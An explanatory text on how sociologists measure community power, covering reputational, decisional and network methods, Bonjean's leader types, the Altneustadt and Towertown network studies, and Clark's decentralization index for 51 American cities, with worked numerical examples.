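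In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) update the procedure by measuring each trait with several questions, estimating the correlations free of measurement error, and testing the requirements statistically instead of by eye. They also allow that a difference between "methods" may be real and interesting in itself, which suits the idea that office, reputation and activity are different forms of power. Their example uses data from 18,047 people, but a city may have only a few hundred plausible leaders, so the same estimates would be much less precise.

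### Does each measure predict something the others miss?

A researcher could also check whether reputation, office and activity each help to predict who gets their way, and whether they predict different outcomes. For example, activity might predict which side wins contested votes, while reputation predicts which proposals people drop before a vote. That would be better evidence of different kinds of power than showing that adding reputation improves a prediction based on activity, because two rough measures of one thing also predict better together than either does alone. If each has a reliability of 0.60, their average has a reliability of 0.75.

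A similar test compares the stages of a decision. Nonprofit Quarterly describes the decisional technique as better at finding people who carry out decisions than people who initiate them, and says it misses those who act behind the scenes. A researcher who records when each participant was active can calculate the overlap between participants and reputed leaders at the beginning and end of each decision. If reputation detects initiators, the overlap should be higher at the beginning.

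Gamson (1966), in *Reputation and resources in community politics*, expected reputation to matter in its own right because he considered it a "stable and generalized persuasion resource" (quoted in Rice). On this view, a good reputational survey measures reputation well, and how people use their reputations is a separate question. If people defer to someone because they think he is powerful, a mistaken belief can become partly true. The political scientist Raymond Wolfinger had argued that the reputational method's findings were often invalidated and never confirmed, and wanted to give it a decent burial, but Gamson preferred a "decent convalescence".

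Rice describes the study as covering 54 New England communities. Gamson's article on rancorous conflict, published the same year, covers 18 New England towns, so 54 may be the number of issues, three per town. Rice gives no figure for how often the reputed leaders were on the winning side.

Any such figure needs a baseline. If reputed leaders were united on all of 54 two-sided issues and their support made no difference, they would be on the winning side about 27 times, and chance could produce 34. A higher number still wouldn't prove that reputation helped. Leaders who mostly oppose change may win often because change is difficult, and some people join whichever side is about to win. A more informative test would compare proposals that had similar backing at the start, some with reputed leaders behind them and some without.

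### Visible, concealed and symbolic leaders

In a 1963 study of Burlington, North Carolina, Bonjean used disagreement among informants to classify leaders. His technique compares two rankings of the same people, one by insiders, usually the top leaders themselves, and one by outsiders, who may be lesser leaders or ordinary residents. Leaders are concealed if insiders rank them much higher than outsiders do, symbolic if outsiders rank them much higher, and visible if the two ranks are close.

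Preston, Spiekerman and Guseman (1972) repeated the procedure in *The Identification of Leadership in Two Texas Communities*. Guseman and Hall reproduce the study's figures for Farmersville, a town of about 10,000 people. Five of the leaders are listed below, and half ranks indicate ties.

| Leader | Rank by top leaders | Rank by lower leaders | Difference | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of urban renewal | 1.5 | 7.5 | −6.0 | Concealed |
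| Mayor | 3.0 | 7.5 | −4.5 | Visible |
| Postmaster | 4.5 | 1.0 | +3.5 | Visible |
| Superintendent of schools | 11.5 | 7.5 | +4.0 | Visible |
| Owner of a pump company | 11.5 | 5.0 | +6.5 | Symbolic |

Ten of the 12 leaders in the full table are visible. The classification looks fragile, because the pump company's owner received only nine nominations in all, and a few votes could have changed his type. A difference between two rankings is also usually less reliable than either ranking. If r is the reliability of each ranking and c is the correlation between them:

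reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

Guseman and Hall report a correlation of 0.46 in Farmersville. If each ranking had a reliability of 0.80, the differences between the rankings would have a reliability of 0.63. If each had a reliability of 0.60, the reliability of the differences would be 0.26, and most of the variation in them would be random.

There is some evidence that the types are real, at least in some places, because they differ by age in a way that random error would not produce. Guseman and Hall report that concealed leaders are often younger than symbolic leaders and have lived in the community for less time. Symbolic leaders are frequently over 60, with more than 20 years' residence. Many have been influential on one issue, which leads residents to assume that they are influential on others.

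The replications had mixed results. In Burlington and in later studies of "Indiana City" and "Cornucopia", Illinois, concealed and symbolic leaders were at opposite ends of the community's social structure. Preston and colleagues found few of either type in two small Texas towns with very different populations and economies, and suggested that the technique would be more useful in larger places. *Visible, Symbolic, and Concealed Leaders in a Kentucky County* (1972) found that leaders were more visible and more closely tied to public office than in the earlier studies. The concealed and symbolic types hardly differed in social position, so the labels may have been mostly noise there, although they helped distinguish members of different factions.

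Bonjean's labels also assume that insiders judge power better because they are present at more of the important decisions. If Gamson is right about reputation, a symbolic leader may have a resource that insiders undervalue, since someone the public overrates can still fill a meeting or help pass a bond issue.

### One kind of power or several?

The best argument for a single kind of power is that the methods normally agree substantially on the top leaders, according to Guseman and Hall. Error would produce this pattern if a few people were far more powerful than the rest, because those few would stay on every list despite several mistakes, while people near the cut-off would appear on some lists and not others. Influence also seems to carry over between issues in some places. D'Antonio and Erickson concluded that most leaders in El Paso were not limited to one area, and in Farmersville the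 people most deeply involved in one program were also influential in others.

The best argument that there are several kinds of power is that different groups of informants can reliably identify different sorts of people. TenHouten and his colleagues interviewed people in homes and businesses, and on the streets outside them, in four poor urban neighborhoods. They found "influential" leaders mainly inside commercial premises and "social" leaders mainly outside them. The researchers in Providence likewise found "street leaders," who had a more militant style than the traditional leaders and sometimes held a veto. It would be odd to treat these leaders as errors in measuring the kind of power a bank president has.

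Campbell and Fiske ask for some convergence between methods, but not complete agreement. They suggest three possibilities if two methods do not converge at all: neither measures the trait, one of them does not, or the trait is not a single thing. They reject the view, once held by the physicist Percy Bridgman, that different sets of operations give different concepts. That view would settle the matter too easily, because there would be three kinds of power, one for each method, whatever the data looked like.

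The most useful evidence would come from the names that appear under only one method. Suppose 20 of the 30 people on a reputational list are missing from the decisional list, and the researcher repeats the reputational survey with a new panel. If the new panel names only five of the 20, most of the disagreement was probably error. If it names 15, random error is a poor explanation, but the informants could still share a bias. The researcher would then need to show that those 15 people influence outcomes, such as which proposals go forward.

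On present evidence, the methods seem more likely to be measuring several related kinds of power than measuring one kind badly. Reputational surveys appear to give similar results when repeated, and the Syracuse lists differed even though the researchers had studied 39 decisions. But without an estimate of the decisional method's reliability, we can't tell how much of the difference would remain after correcting for measurement error.

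### When all the methods agree and are still wrong

Perfect agreement would not answer Bachrach and Baratz's objection about issues that never reach a decision. Suppose a town's largest employer pays very little property tax and nobody raises the matter. The decisional study has no dispute to follow, the positional study covers the organizations that already exist, and the reputational study's informants may think of the people who were prominent in public disputes. All three lists could match and still omit the employer. Campbell and Fiske's procedure wouldn't reveal the problem, because it only compares the measures the researcher has.

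Pluralists doubted that anyone could study such cases. Wolfinger argued that researchers must study events, not non-events. In *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), Merelman invokes Karl Popper's requirement that a theory be open to disproof. If an elite's victory and the absence of any dispute both prove its power, it is hard to see what could count against the claim. Merelman also thought past and present demonstrations of power were the least fallible guide to what people now expect from the powerful. If residents keep quiet because they fear the employer, someone has presumably seen it punish an opponent, and a study that covers enough years might find the incident.

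That reply is less convincing where the employer has never had to act because everyone already knows how important it is. Researchers can still make the objection testable by asking residents about grievances they have not raised, as well as current issues, and looking for similar towns where the same grievance did become an issue. They can then trace who discouraged people from raising it. Bachrach and Baratz applied their approach in Baltimore, and Rice reports their claim that it would work in any community. Hunter's separate interviews with Black leaders and welfare workers in Atlanta are a simpler precedent.

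## Mapping ties among leaders and organizations

In a network study, researchers record which leaders deal with each other, what they deal with each other about, and which side each takes when an issue comes up. A list of leaders alone doesn't show whether they work together. The same thirty names could belong to one group that meets every week or to two groups that barely speak.

Hunter asked his Atlanta leaders how well they knew one another, but the mathematics for analyzing such answers came later. Pappi (2015), in *Themenschwerpunkte einer Wissenschaftlerlaufbahn*, a memoir of his research career, credits the mathematician Frank Harary and Dorwin Cartwright, who directed a group dynamics research center at the University of Michigan, with showing in the 1960s how to analyze social networks using graph theory. Graph theory is the mathematics of points and the lines between them.

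### From interviews to a matrix

The researcher first chooses the actors, usually from a positional or reputational list. Each person then marks everyone on the full list with whom he or she does business, meets socially, or discusses city affairs. The answers go into a matrix with one row and one column per person.

Here is an invented example with five people. Each cell shows how many of the three kinds of tie a pair has.

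| | Banker | Manufacturer | Editor | Mayor | Union leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | – | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Manufacturer | 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Editor | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Mayor | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Union leader | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |

The banker and the manufacturer do business, meet socially and discuss city affairs. The mayor and the union leader meet socially and discuss city affairs. The editor discusses city affairs with the banker and the mayor.

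Centrality is a general name for measures of how well placed someone is in a network. The simplest is the number of ties. Distance is the number of steps on the shortest path between two people, so the manufacturer is three steps from the mayor, through the banker and the editor. A person's average distance to everyone else is a second measure of centrality. A third, called betweenness, counts the pairs of other people whose shortest path runs through that person. (If a pair has several equally short paths, each path counts as a fraction.)

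| | Ties | Average distance | Pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 4 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Manufacturer | 3 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Editor | 2 | 1.50 | 4 |
| Mayor | 3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| Union leader | 2 | 2.50 | 0 |

The banker has four ties, the most of anyone, but three are with the manufacturer. The editor has only two ties but is closest to everyone on average, and every path between the two business leaders and the two politicians runs through the editor.

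None of these measures accounts for how important a person's contacts are. MDRC's *Power in Community Networks*, from an American research organization, distinguishes two ways in which a local organization can be influential: it may be able to call on many other agencies to help with a project, or it may have exclusive connections to powerful bodies that can bring in money or change policy. The union leader knows only the mayor and ties for last on all three measures. If the mayor controls the budget, that one contact could matter more than all of the banker's contacts.

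### Testing whether ties match sides

To see whether the map helps explain a dispute, the researcher records each person's position and checks whether people with ties take the same side. Suppose the banker, the manufacturer and the editor support a new freeway, and the mayor and the union leader oppose it. Three of the four pairs with direct ties agree, compared with only one of the six pairs without them.

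Chance could easily produce a relationship that looks this strong. There are ten ways to put two of these people on one side and three on the other, and two of the ten produce at least three agreeing pairs among the four with ties, so a random split would do at least as well one time in five. The test is much more informative with 40 or 50 leaders, but the researcher still has to reshuffle the sides this way instead of treating each pair as a separate observation, because one person belongs to many pairs.

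Counts of ties within and between groups also need to be compared with the counts expected by chance. Linton Freeman, who had led the Syracuse study, gives an example in the International Network for Social Network Analysis' *Connections* (1979). In an earlier experiment, students in an international residence passed booklets to friends, who passed them on in turn. Of 86 passes, 35 went to someone on a different floor of the same building and only seven to a roommate, and the original researchers concluded that living close together mattered little. But a student has far fewer roommates than neighbors on other floors. After allowing for this, Freeman found that the students did tend to choose friends who lived nearby.

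Researchers could make the same mistake in a city. If 20 of 40 leaders are in business, each of those 20 has 19 potential business contacts among the other 39 leaders. By chance alone, about half of a business leader's contacts would be in business.

### Altneustadt: choosing and ranking the leaders

The best-known network study of a local elite is Laumann and Pappi's *Networks of Collective Action* (1976). The American sociologist Edward Laumann and the German sociologist Franz Urban Pappi studied a small German city they called Altneustadt. They also surveyed residents, asking among other things about their preferences on four local controversies. Pappi recalls that his application for the project's grant, which he won in 1970, hadn't included a study of the elite.

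Laumann and Pappi identified the top influentials and their institutional sectors, then ranked them by influence. Pappi (1981), in *Die Netzwerkanalyse als Methode zur Untersuchung der Struktur kommunaler Eliten*, explains the reasoning behind this kind of design. The researcher starts with a positional list, whose sectors should include at least the party groups on the city council, the city administration, business, schools and churches, and voluntary associations.

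The researcher then asks these position-holders which of them are generally influential. A person's power status is the number of times they are named, and a sector's is the average for its members. Pappi also treats the question as a test of whether the position-holders are a real group. If others name someone as influential, they presumably take that person into account when a decision comes up. A bank director whom nobody names has a high post but may not be part of the elite in practice.

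Pappi kept particular decisions out of this stage. If researchers draw the map from who influenced which decision, they can't use it to explain those decisions. He wanted to measure the lasting structure first, so that a study could test whether it affected later outcomes. Otherwise, as he put it, some people might belong to the elite while others made the decisions.

A simple count of namings can mislead when some sectors name far more people than others. Pappi's answer was a model of the odds that members of sector i name members of sector j:

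log(namings made / namings not made) = θ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ

Suppose ten business leaders can each name any of six council leaders, which gives 60 possible namings. If they make 40 of them, the odds are 40 to 20, or two to one. The model splits the logarithm of those odds into four parts. θ reflects how common namings are overall, αᵢ how freely sector i names people, and βⱼ how often people name sector j. γᵢⱼ is what remains, such as business leaders naming council leaders more than the two sectors' general habits would predict. If every γ is zero and each sector's α equals its β, namings are mutual and a sector's power depends only on how much it takes part.

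Pappi preferred sectors to individuals because researchers can compare relations between sectors from one city to another. The disadvantage is that a sector may not act as a unit. He thought the political sector was the least likely to do so, since parties are by definition lasting coalitions, so he treated the party groups on the council separately.

### Altneustadt: drawing the map

For the elite study, Laumann and Pappi mapped several networks separately, including private contacts and discussion of city politics, and calculated the path distances between leaders in each. They used two techniques to make the results readable.

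One method is condensation, which reduces a network of ties to a much smaller diagram of how groups relate. The ties have a direction, because A may name B without B naming A. The researcher finds groups in which everyone can reach everyone else by following ties in their direction, then shrinks each group to a single point. Laumann and Pappi describe a dominant clique in Altneustadt around the Christian Democrats (CDU) and a rival one around the Social Democrats (SPD), with further divisions inside each.

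The other technique, smallest space analysis, places the leaders on a page so that pairs with short path distances are close together and pairs with long ones are far apart. The match is rarely perfect, so the analyst tries to preserve the order of the distances rather than their exact size. In the five-person example, the editor would be in the middle, with the business leaders on one side and the politicians on the other.

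Pappi distinguishes two ways power might be distributed on such a map. The main divide could be between a center, made up of the council and administration, and a periphery of business, schools, churches and associations, or it could be between political coalitions. The two party cliques suggest that Altneustadt fit the second pattern at least partly. The distinction affects whether a city is described as centralized, because a city with a strong center and two evenly matched coalitions might count as centralized under the first pattern but not the second.

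### From the map to outcomes

Laumann and Pappi also charted how leaders and organizations divided over local issues. Predicting who wins is harder than predicting who sides with whom, because it requires some account of how leaders use their influence. Pappi and his colleagues used a model by the sociologist James Coleman in their second study of the city. In this model, people give up control over issues they care little about in exchange for control over issues they care about more. An actor's power is the value of what it controls, and an issue is valuable if powerful actors are interested in it:

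power of an actor = sum over issues of (its share of control × value of the issue)

value of an issue = sum over actors of (share of the actor's interest × power of the actor)

Suppose the council controls 90% of decisions on schools and 40% of decisions on the downtown, and business controls the rest. The council's interest is 40% in schools and 60% in the downtown, while business cares only about the downtown. The two equations have a single solution, in which the downtown has a value of 0.8 and schools 0.2. The council's power is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. Although the council controls 65% of decisions on average, it has only half the power, because business controls most decisions on the more valuable issue.

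After free trading, the council would control schools completely, and its share of control over the downtown would fall from 40% to 37.5%. Business would therefore have the advantage in the model if the two sides disagreed about the downtown.

This version assumes that anyone can trade with anyone. Pappi took that as the null hypothesis and proposed to test whether leaders mostly trade within the coalitions visible on the map. If they do, a model that allows only those trades should predict outcomes better than one that ignores the network. In 1981, five years after the book, he still presented this as a thesis to test. This test is more demanding than showing that friends vote alike, since the council and business might never make the trade in the example if they belonged to rival coalitions.

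The design combines the three older methods in one dataset. Researchers use positions to choose whom to interview, reputation to measure each person's standing, and decisions as the outcomes. But the measures aren't independent, because position-holders can name only other position-holders. To calculate how often the measures agree, researchers would also have to ask for names from outside the list of position-holders.

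Pappi acknowledged that people from outside the elite take part in individual issues, but he expected them to fit into the existing structure without changing it. A study could test this by counting how often these newcomers started a proposal or were on the winning side against established leaders.

### Flows between organizations

People change jobs and retire, and organizations hold much local power. Galaskiewicz (1979) therefore took organizations as the actors in *Exchange networks and community politics*, a book based on his University of Chicago thesis. He traced flows of money, information and support among them in a midwestern city with the pseudonym Towertown. Andrews and Herzberg (1985), who included the Towertown data in a collection of datasets, describe Towertown as a city of 32,000 people about 60 miles from a large metropolitan center, with a state university of almost 24,000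 students. Chicago sociologists identified 109 formal organizations there.

With 109 organizations, there are 109 × 108 = 11,772 possible flows of each kind, counting each direction separately, and more than 35,000 for all three. Most of these flows will not occur. Direction is important, especially for money. An organization that gives to 20 others may be able to influence all of them, while one that receives from 20 others may be dependent or very good at raising funds. An agency with a single funder is more exposed than one with 20, although the second has more ties.

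Measuring each type of tie separately also keeps the results from depending on which type a researcher asks about. Baldassarri and Diani (2007) compared networks of civic associations in Glasgow and Bristol. In both cities, strong ties of shared identity held associations together in dense clusters, while fewer, more practical exchanges connected the clusters. A researcher who asked only about identity ties would have missed many of the connections between clusters and thought the two cities more fragmented than they were.

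Organizations can also be connected through people who serve in several of them. An Indiana study took this approach, and Lewis repeated the study twelve years later in *Persistence and Change in Interorganizational Elite Networks*.

Recent work has moved toward neighborhoods and practical problems. MDRC (2022) used social network analysis to study how neighborhood organizations collaborate, whether patterns of collaboration and leadership differ between neighborhoods, and how those patterns depend on the problem. According to the report, there has been almost no formal measurement of how community organizations work together. This is a little surprising more than 40 years after the Towertown study, and it suggests that researchers have rarely repeated the exercise. Unlike Galaskiewicz, MDRC wants to know which patterns help organizations get collective work done, and a network could be good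 for that without showing who prevails when organizations disagree.

### Comparing the maps of two cities

In 1977 Laumann, Peter Marsden and Galaskiewicz extended the Altneustadt approach to the elite of Towertown, which made it possible to compare a German and an American city using similar data. Comparing density, the share of possible ties that exist, can mislead when the lists of leaders differ in length. If each leader has ten contacts, density is about 20% with 50 leaders on the list and 10% with 100, so the larger elite would seem more loosely connected even though its members have just as many contacts.

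Blockmodel analysis, a more ambitious approach, compares roles instead of individuals. It puts people in the same position if they have similar ties to everyone else, whether or not they know each other. Two contractors who never meet but both depend on the same banker would share a position. The analyst can then study how different kinds of ties combine. In one city, for example, people might always discuss politics with the friends of their business partners.

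Breiger and Pattison (1978), in *The Joint Role Structure of Two Communities' Elites*, used this method on the elites of two small cities and claimed to have identified precisely which features of the role structure they shared. McConaghy (1981), in *The Common Role Structure: Improved Blockmodeling Methods Applied to Two Communities' Elites*, showed that the claim was incorrect because their procedure imposes every rule that holds in either city, while a shared structure should contain only the rules that hold in both. McConaghy calculated the common structure, and the results contradicted Breiger and Pattison's account.

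The episode is a good reason to publish the underlying matrices. In a heading in their book, Laumann and Pappi ask whether Altneustadt is a case of the fruit fly, the geneticists' standard laboratory animal, and the city did become something like that. Pappi notes that Ronald Burt and Ronald Breiger, both doctoral students at the time, tested competing methods on its data. But however many methods are tried on Altneustadt, the results still describe only that city.

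Mapping dozens of cities this way would be very expensive. In the same issue of the International Network for Social Network Analysis's bulletin as Freeman's note, Herman Turk and Mitsuyo Hanada reported a much cheaper approach, which they tried in 104 of the largest American cities. They predicted whether each city had associations that could act as a hub for its other organizations. They expected such hubs to be most common in cities with a moderate number of organizations, because having more organizations increases the need for coordination but also makes it harder. Their improved equation explained only 15% of the variation among cities, even on this very rough measure.

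### Missing people and mistaken ties

Network measures are unusually sensitive to missing data. Losing one respondent in 40 has little effect on an average in an ordinary survey, but leaving the editor out of the five-person example would split the network in two.

The first danger is a badly drawn boundary. Pappi would include organizations headquartered in the city, because their location makes them locally dependent whatever they do. He would judge outside bodies by the kind of decision they make. He would exclude a state ministry that sets rules for all cities of a certain type, but might include an authority that can instruct a local office about this city in particular. This is sensible, though it leaves out general rules that affect one city much more than others.

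Refusals do more damage in a network study than in a survey of individuals because each tie involves two people. Suppose 40 of 50 leaders agree to an interview. That is 80% of the leaders, but both members answer in only 780 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 64%, and neither answers in 45. The researcher can fill many of the gaps by accepting one person's report of a tie, but then has to decide what to do when two people who both answered disagree.

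That decision can greatly change the map. Suppose 100 of the 1,225 pairs have a tie and everyone answers. Each person reports a real tie 80% of the time and a nonexistent one 5% of the time, independently of the other person.

| Rule | Real ties recorded | False ties recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Either person reports it | 96 | about 110 |
| Both people report it | 64 | about 3 |

Accepting a tie when either report includes it finds nearly all the real ties, but more than half of the ties on the map are then false. Requiring both reports misses a third of the real ties. False ties are particularly harmful to measures of distance. If the five-person map wrongly included a tie between the manufacturer and the union leader, the line of contacts would become a ring. Each person would then connect only one pair, including the editor, who connects four on the correct map.

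In later work on national policy, Pappi and his colleagues counted a flow of information only when both sender and receiver confirmed it. This rule seems better for finding the people who connect separate groups, though researchers should still check how much the results change if one party's report is enough. Records such as minutes, grants and contracts can supplement people's memories of formal ties, but they are little help with private conversations.

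Interviewing everyone is also costly. *Network insiders and observers* (2020) compares two ways to identify influential people in a community, which are to ask all its members or to ask a smaller number of people who know the community but don't take part in it. It finds that observers are more cost-effective but may be less accurate. They might be enough for choosing whom to involve in a program, which was the study's purpose. They are less suited to calculating distances, which requires data on the ties themselves, because an observer may know that the editor is influential without knowing whom the editor telephones.

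### Ties are not influence

Even a perfect map of contacts doesn't show power in Dahl's sense, because two people can talk every day without either changing what the other does. An editor with ties to both business and city hall might broker agreements between them or only pass messages along. A chamber of commerce secretary who arranges everyone's meetings will have many ties but perhaps very little influence over decisions.

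People may also form ties because they already agree. If opponents of a freeway meet while fighting it, a later survey will show that people with ties took the same side, even though the dispute created the ties. Measuring the structure separately from particular decisions, as Pappi wanted to do, is only a partial safeguard, because people asked a general question about their contacts may still name recent allies. It is better to map the network before an issue arises and then see who takes which side, but few researchers know in advance what a city will argue about.

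Network maps also show little about what people want. Mizruchi lists the role of norms and culture and human agency among the controversies in a review of network research. Two bankers could have identical positions on the map even if only one of them took any interest in the city. A researcher can look for such differences by finding people with similar positions who behaved differently on the same issue, and asking those who talked to them whether the conversation changed what they did.

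## Choosing many cities and one questionnaire

By the late 1960s, enough studies of single cities had been published to try classifying them. Michael Aiken classified the power structures of 31 American communities as pyramidal, factional, coalitional or amorphous. He then compared these classes with the federal money each city had obtained for poverty programs, urban renewal and low-rent housing. *Community Structure and Mobilization* (Aiken and Alford, 1968) reports that cities with more dispersed power had obtained more money, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.43. With 31 cities, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the weakest of these could easily be due to chance.

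The way the 31 communities were chosen is a bigger problem than their small number. Researchers picked them one at a time, often because a town was nearby or already had an interesting reputation, instead of sampling from a list of American cities. Each researcher also used the method he preferred. As with Atlanta and New Haven, differences in the findings could come from the methods instead of the cities, and adding another 50 studies chosen in the same way wouldn't help.

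Case studies also seldom record the same facts. Aiken and Alford complain that almost none of the researchers, whatever their method, measured what the city government went on to do. The researchers assumed that whoever held power could get things done. *Community Power and Community Mobilization*, an article based on the same 31 communities, also complains that scholars argued about methods and imagery but seldom asked what difference concentrated power made to residents.

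A planned sample deals with much of this. The researcher selects cities at random from a complete list, asks the same questions in all of them at about the same time, and collects the same figures on spending and population. The sample will include cities where little is happening, which are rare in case studies because few researchers would spend a year studying one.

### Drawing the Permanent Community Sample

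Peter Rossi, Robert Crain and James Vanecko developed the Permanent Community Sample at the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organization at the University of Chicago. Rossi and Crain published an account of it in 1968. Vanecko (1970), in *Community Organization Efforts, Political and Institutional Change, and the Diffusion of Change*, describes it as a probability sample of cities with at least 50,000 people, stratified by population. NORC had interviewers in each city and kept in touch with informed local observers, mostly social scientists and newspaper reporters. A researcher with a new question could therefore use this field staff instead of assembling a new one in 50 places.

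Stratifying means dividing the cities into size groups and sampling separately from each. A simple random sample would contain mostly small cities, because most cities are small, and might include too few large ones to analyze. But if large cities have a better chance of selection, the researcher has to correct for that when describing cities in general. Suppose a country has 240 small cities and 60 large ones, and the sample includes 25 from each group. If the average decentralization score is 5 in the small cities and 8 in the large ones, the sample average is 6.5, but the average across all 300 cities is (240 × 5 + 60 × 8) / 300 = 5.6.

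The 1967 survey covered 51 cities. *Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making* (Clark, 2008), the archive record for the data, gives their populations as 50,000 to 750,000 and places them in 22 states. The upper limit excludes New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. The sample includes Atlanta but not New Haven. At least eight of the cities, including Berkeley, Palo Alto and San Jose, are in California.

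Some of the 51 cities in the sample are neighbors, including Boston, Cambridge and Malden; Minneapolis and St. Paul; and Newark and Irvington. Neighboring cities can share employers, newspapers and a state legislature, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of scattered cities would.

### Whom the interviewers questioned

Terry Clark, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the study of decision-making in these cities. Interviewers questioned people who held particular posts. Clark's archive record lists seven: the mayor, the president of the Chamber of Commerce, the president of the largest bank, a leading newspaper editor or publisher, a labor leader, and the chairmen of the Democratic and Republican parties.

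The record lists eight interviews per city, or 408 in total. *Policy Responsiveness and Fiscal Strain in 51 American Communities* (1984), a teaching manual that came with a set of the data, gives 12 per city, which would make 612. The most likely explanation is that eight people answered as general informants and the others as specialists in one field, such as health or urban renewal, but this is a guess.

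The number matters because informants supply the names that go into Clark's measure of decentralization, and more informants will supply more names. Suppose a city has ten minor actors, and each informant has a one in ten chance of mentioning any one of them. With n informants, the expected number mentioned at least once is

10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This gives 5.7 actors with eight informants and 7.2 with 12. If two of the eight refuse an interview, the count falls to 4.7, and the city looks more centralized only because fewer people were interviewed. A researcher can limit the problem by counting only actors whom at least two informants mention, or by comparing cities with the same number of completed interviews.

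Choosing informants by the posts they hold makes the panels comparable, since every city of this size has a mayor and a largest bank. But none of the seven posts belongs to a neighborhood group or a Black organization, so every panel lacks their views. Hunter had found a different agenda in Atlanta when he asked Black leaders and welfare workers. Researchers later tested directly how accurate such informants are and how much money they save.

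### From answers to an index

Clark's 20 questions for each informant covered four issues: urban renewal, the election of the mayor, air pollution and the anti-poverty program. For each issue, the interviewer asked who had initiated action, who had supported it, who had opposed it, who had mediated between the sides, and whose views had prevailed.

Clark called this an "ersatz decisional method". Like Dahl, he asked about particular decisions and the stages they went through, but he relied on informants' accounts instead of reconstructing the events from minutes and long interviews. The method is therefore closer to a reputational survey than its name suggests, although asking who opposed the renewal plan leaves less room for vague impressions than asking who runs the city.

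The next step is to turn the answers into a list of actors for each issue. An actor may be an office or an organization as well as a person. Clark's index of decentralization combines the number of actors with the extent to which the same ones appear in several issues. A simplified version shows how this works. Let T be the total number of appearances, counting an actor once for every issue it takes part in, and U the number of different actors:

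average number of actors per issue = T / 4

share of appearances that are not repeats = U / T

decentralization = (T / 4) × (U / T) = U / 4

Here are two invented cities.

| Issue | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Urban renewal | Mayor, bank, newspaper, Chamber of Commerce, renewal director | Mayor, renewal director, downtown merchants, homeowners' group |
| Mayoral election | Mayor, bank, newspaper, Chamber of Commerce | Mayor, Democratic chairman, Republican chairman, labor council |
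| Air pollution | Mayor, newspaper, Chamber of Commerce, steel company | Health department, power company, newspaper, League of Women Voters |
| Anti-poverty program | Mayor, bank, newspaper | Mayor, ministers' association, welfare council, school board |

Both cities have 16 appearances, an average of four actors per issue. City A has only six different actors, so its score is 6/4 = 1.5. City B has 14, so its score is 14/4 = 3.5. The scores differ only because actors in City A take part in more issues each, on average. A researcher who looked only at participation in each issue would think the two cities identical.

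Very different cities can also get the same score. Suppose eight organizations take part in all four issues in one city, while in another each issue has two participants who appear nowhere else. Both cities have eight different actors and score 2, but the first has a broad group that settles everything together and the second has four pairs of specialists. The two components are therefore worth publishing along with the index.

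### Spending and urban renewal

Clark had to collect separate evidence on what the cities did, and he added census figures, reports from the Department of Housing and Urban Development and entries from the *Municipal Yearbook*. In his 1968 article on the 51 cities, he used two outcomes, general budget expenditures and urban renewal spending.

He expected centralized cities to spend more. According to Aiken and Alford, he reasoned that a community with dispersed power is poorly coordinated and so produces less, unless some "integrative mechanism" brings its parts together. There was some support for this. Crain and Donald Rosenthal had found that cities with high-status populations had more controversy, more dispersed decision-making and governments that tended toward immobility. But Robert Lineberry and Edmund Fowler had found that taxes and spending were lower in cities with a city manager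 and nonpartisan, at-large elections, which many scholars thought were more centralized.

Contrary to Clark's hypothesis, the more decentralized cities had higher general expenditures and spent more on urban renewal. Aiken's coding of the 31 case studies agrees with this result, which is some reassurance because he classified the cities by a completely different method. The agreement is only partial because Aiken measured success in obtaining federal grants. A city can win a grant without raising local taxes, which a bigger city budget usually requires.

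To explain the reversal, Clark distinguished decisions by how fragile they are. A decision is fragile if a small, determined opposition can stop it, as with putting fluoride in the water. A centralized leadership may push such a measure through before opponents organize. By 1967, city budgets and urban renewal were established activities with staff and regular funding, so opponents could not easily stop them. A larger number of participants mainly meant more people who wanted something.

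He later developed a second explanation, summarized in the title of a 1972 paper, "Centralization encourages public goods, but decentralization generates separable goods". Bova and Worley (1991), in *NORC Bibliography of Publications 1941-1991*, list the paper among those based on the survey. Public goods, such as clean air, benefit everyone whether or not they helped to obtain them. Separable goods, such as jobs and contracts, go to particular people. If the mayor needs the consent of ten independent groups, it may be easiest to give each group something of its own, which raises the budget. Each group has little reason to fight for cleaner air, because the other nine would enjoy it too.

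The second explanation is more useful because it predicts different results for different kinds of spending. Decentralized cities should have more patronage jobs and neighborhood projects, but no better record on air quality. Total expenditure can't test this, since it adds the two kinds of goods together. Later research also supports looking at how cities divide their budgets. Using a much larger sample of local governments, *Who or What Governs* (Hajnal and Trounstine 2010) found that economic constraints largely determine what a government can do, but that politics, institutions and local needs also affect the balance between redistribution, basic services and development.

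### Is it decentralization that raises spending?

Clark found that reformed institutions (a city manager with nonpartisan and at-large elections) were associated with centralized power. He also counted these institutions among the integrative mechanisms that make up for decentralization. Aiken and Alford thought this was a contradiction, because the same institutions could not logically produce centralized decision-making and also offset the effects of decentralized decision-making.

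This goes a little too far. A city manager could reduce the number of groups that take part and also help the remaining ones to cooperate. The two effects would be possible to separate in an equation such as

spending = a + b × decentralization + c × reform + d × (decentralization × reform)

Clark's original hypothesis requires b to be negative and d positive. But reformed cities are mostly centralized. If 25 of the 51 cities had reformed governments and only five of those were decentralized, the estimate of d would depend largely on those five. Aiken and Alford's objection is stronger as a practical one, because the sample has too few of the cities needed to test Clark's hypothesis.

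City size raises a more serious doubt. Large cities have more organizations that can take part in decisions, and they may also spend more per person for reasons unrelated to power. In their own study of 676 cities with more than 25,000 people, Aiken and Alford found that larger and older cities had obtained more poverty money per person even after they allowed for political structure and the needs of the population. To see how much size could matter, suppose decentralization correlates at 0.35 with spending, and each correlates at 0.50 with city size. The correlation between decentralization and spending among cities of the same size would be

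(0.35 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.10 / 0.75 = 0.13

Most of the apparent effect would disappear. Any claim about the effects of decentralization depends partly on what predicts it.

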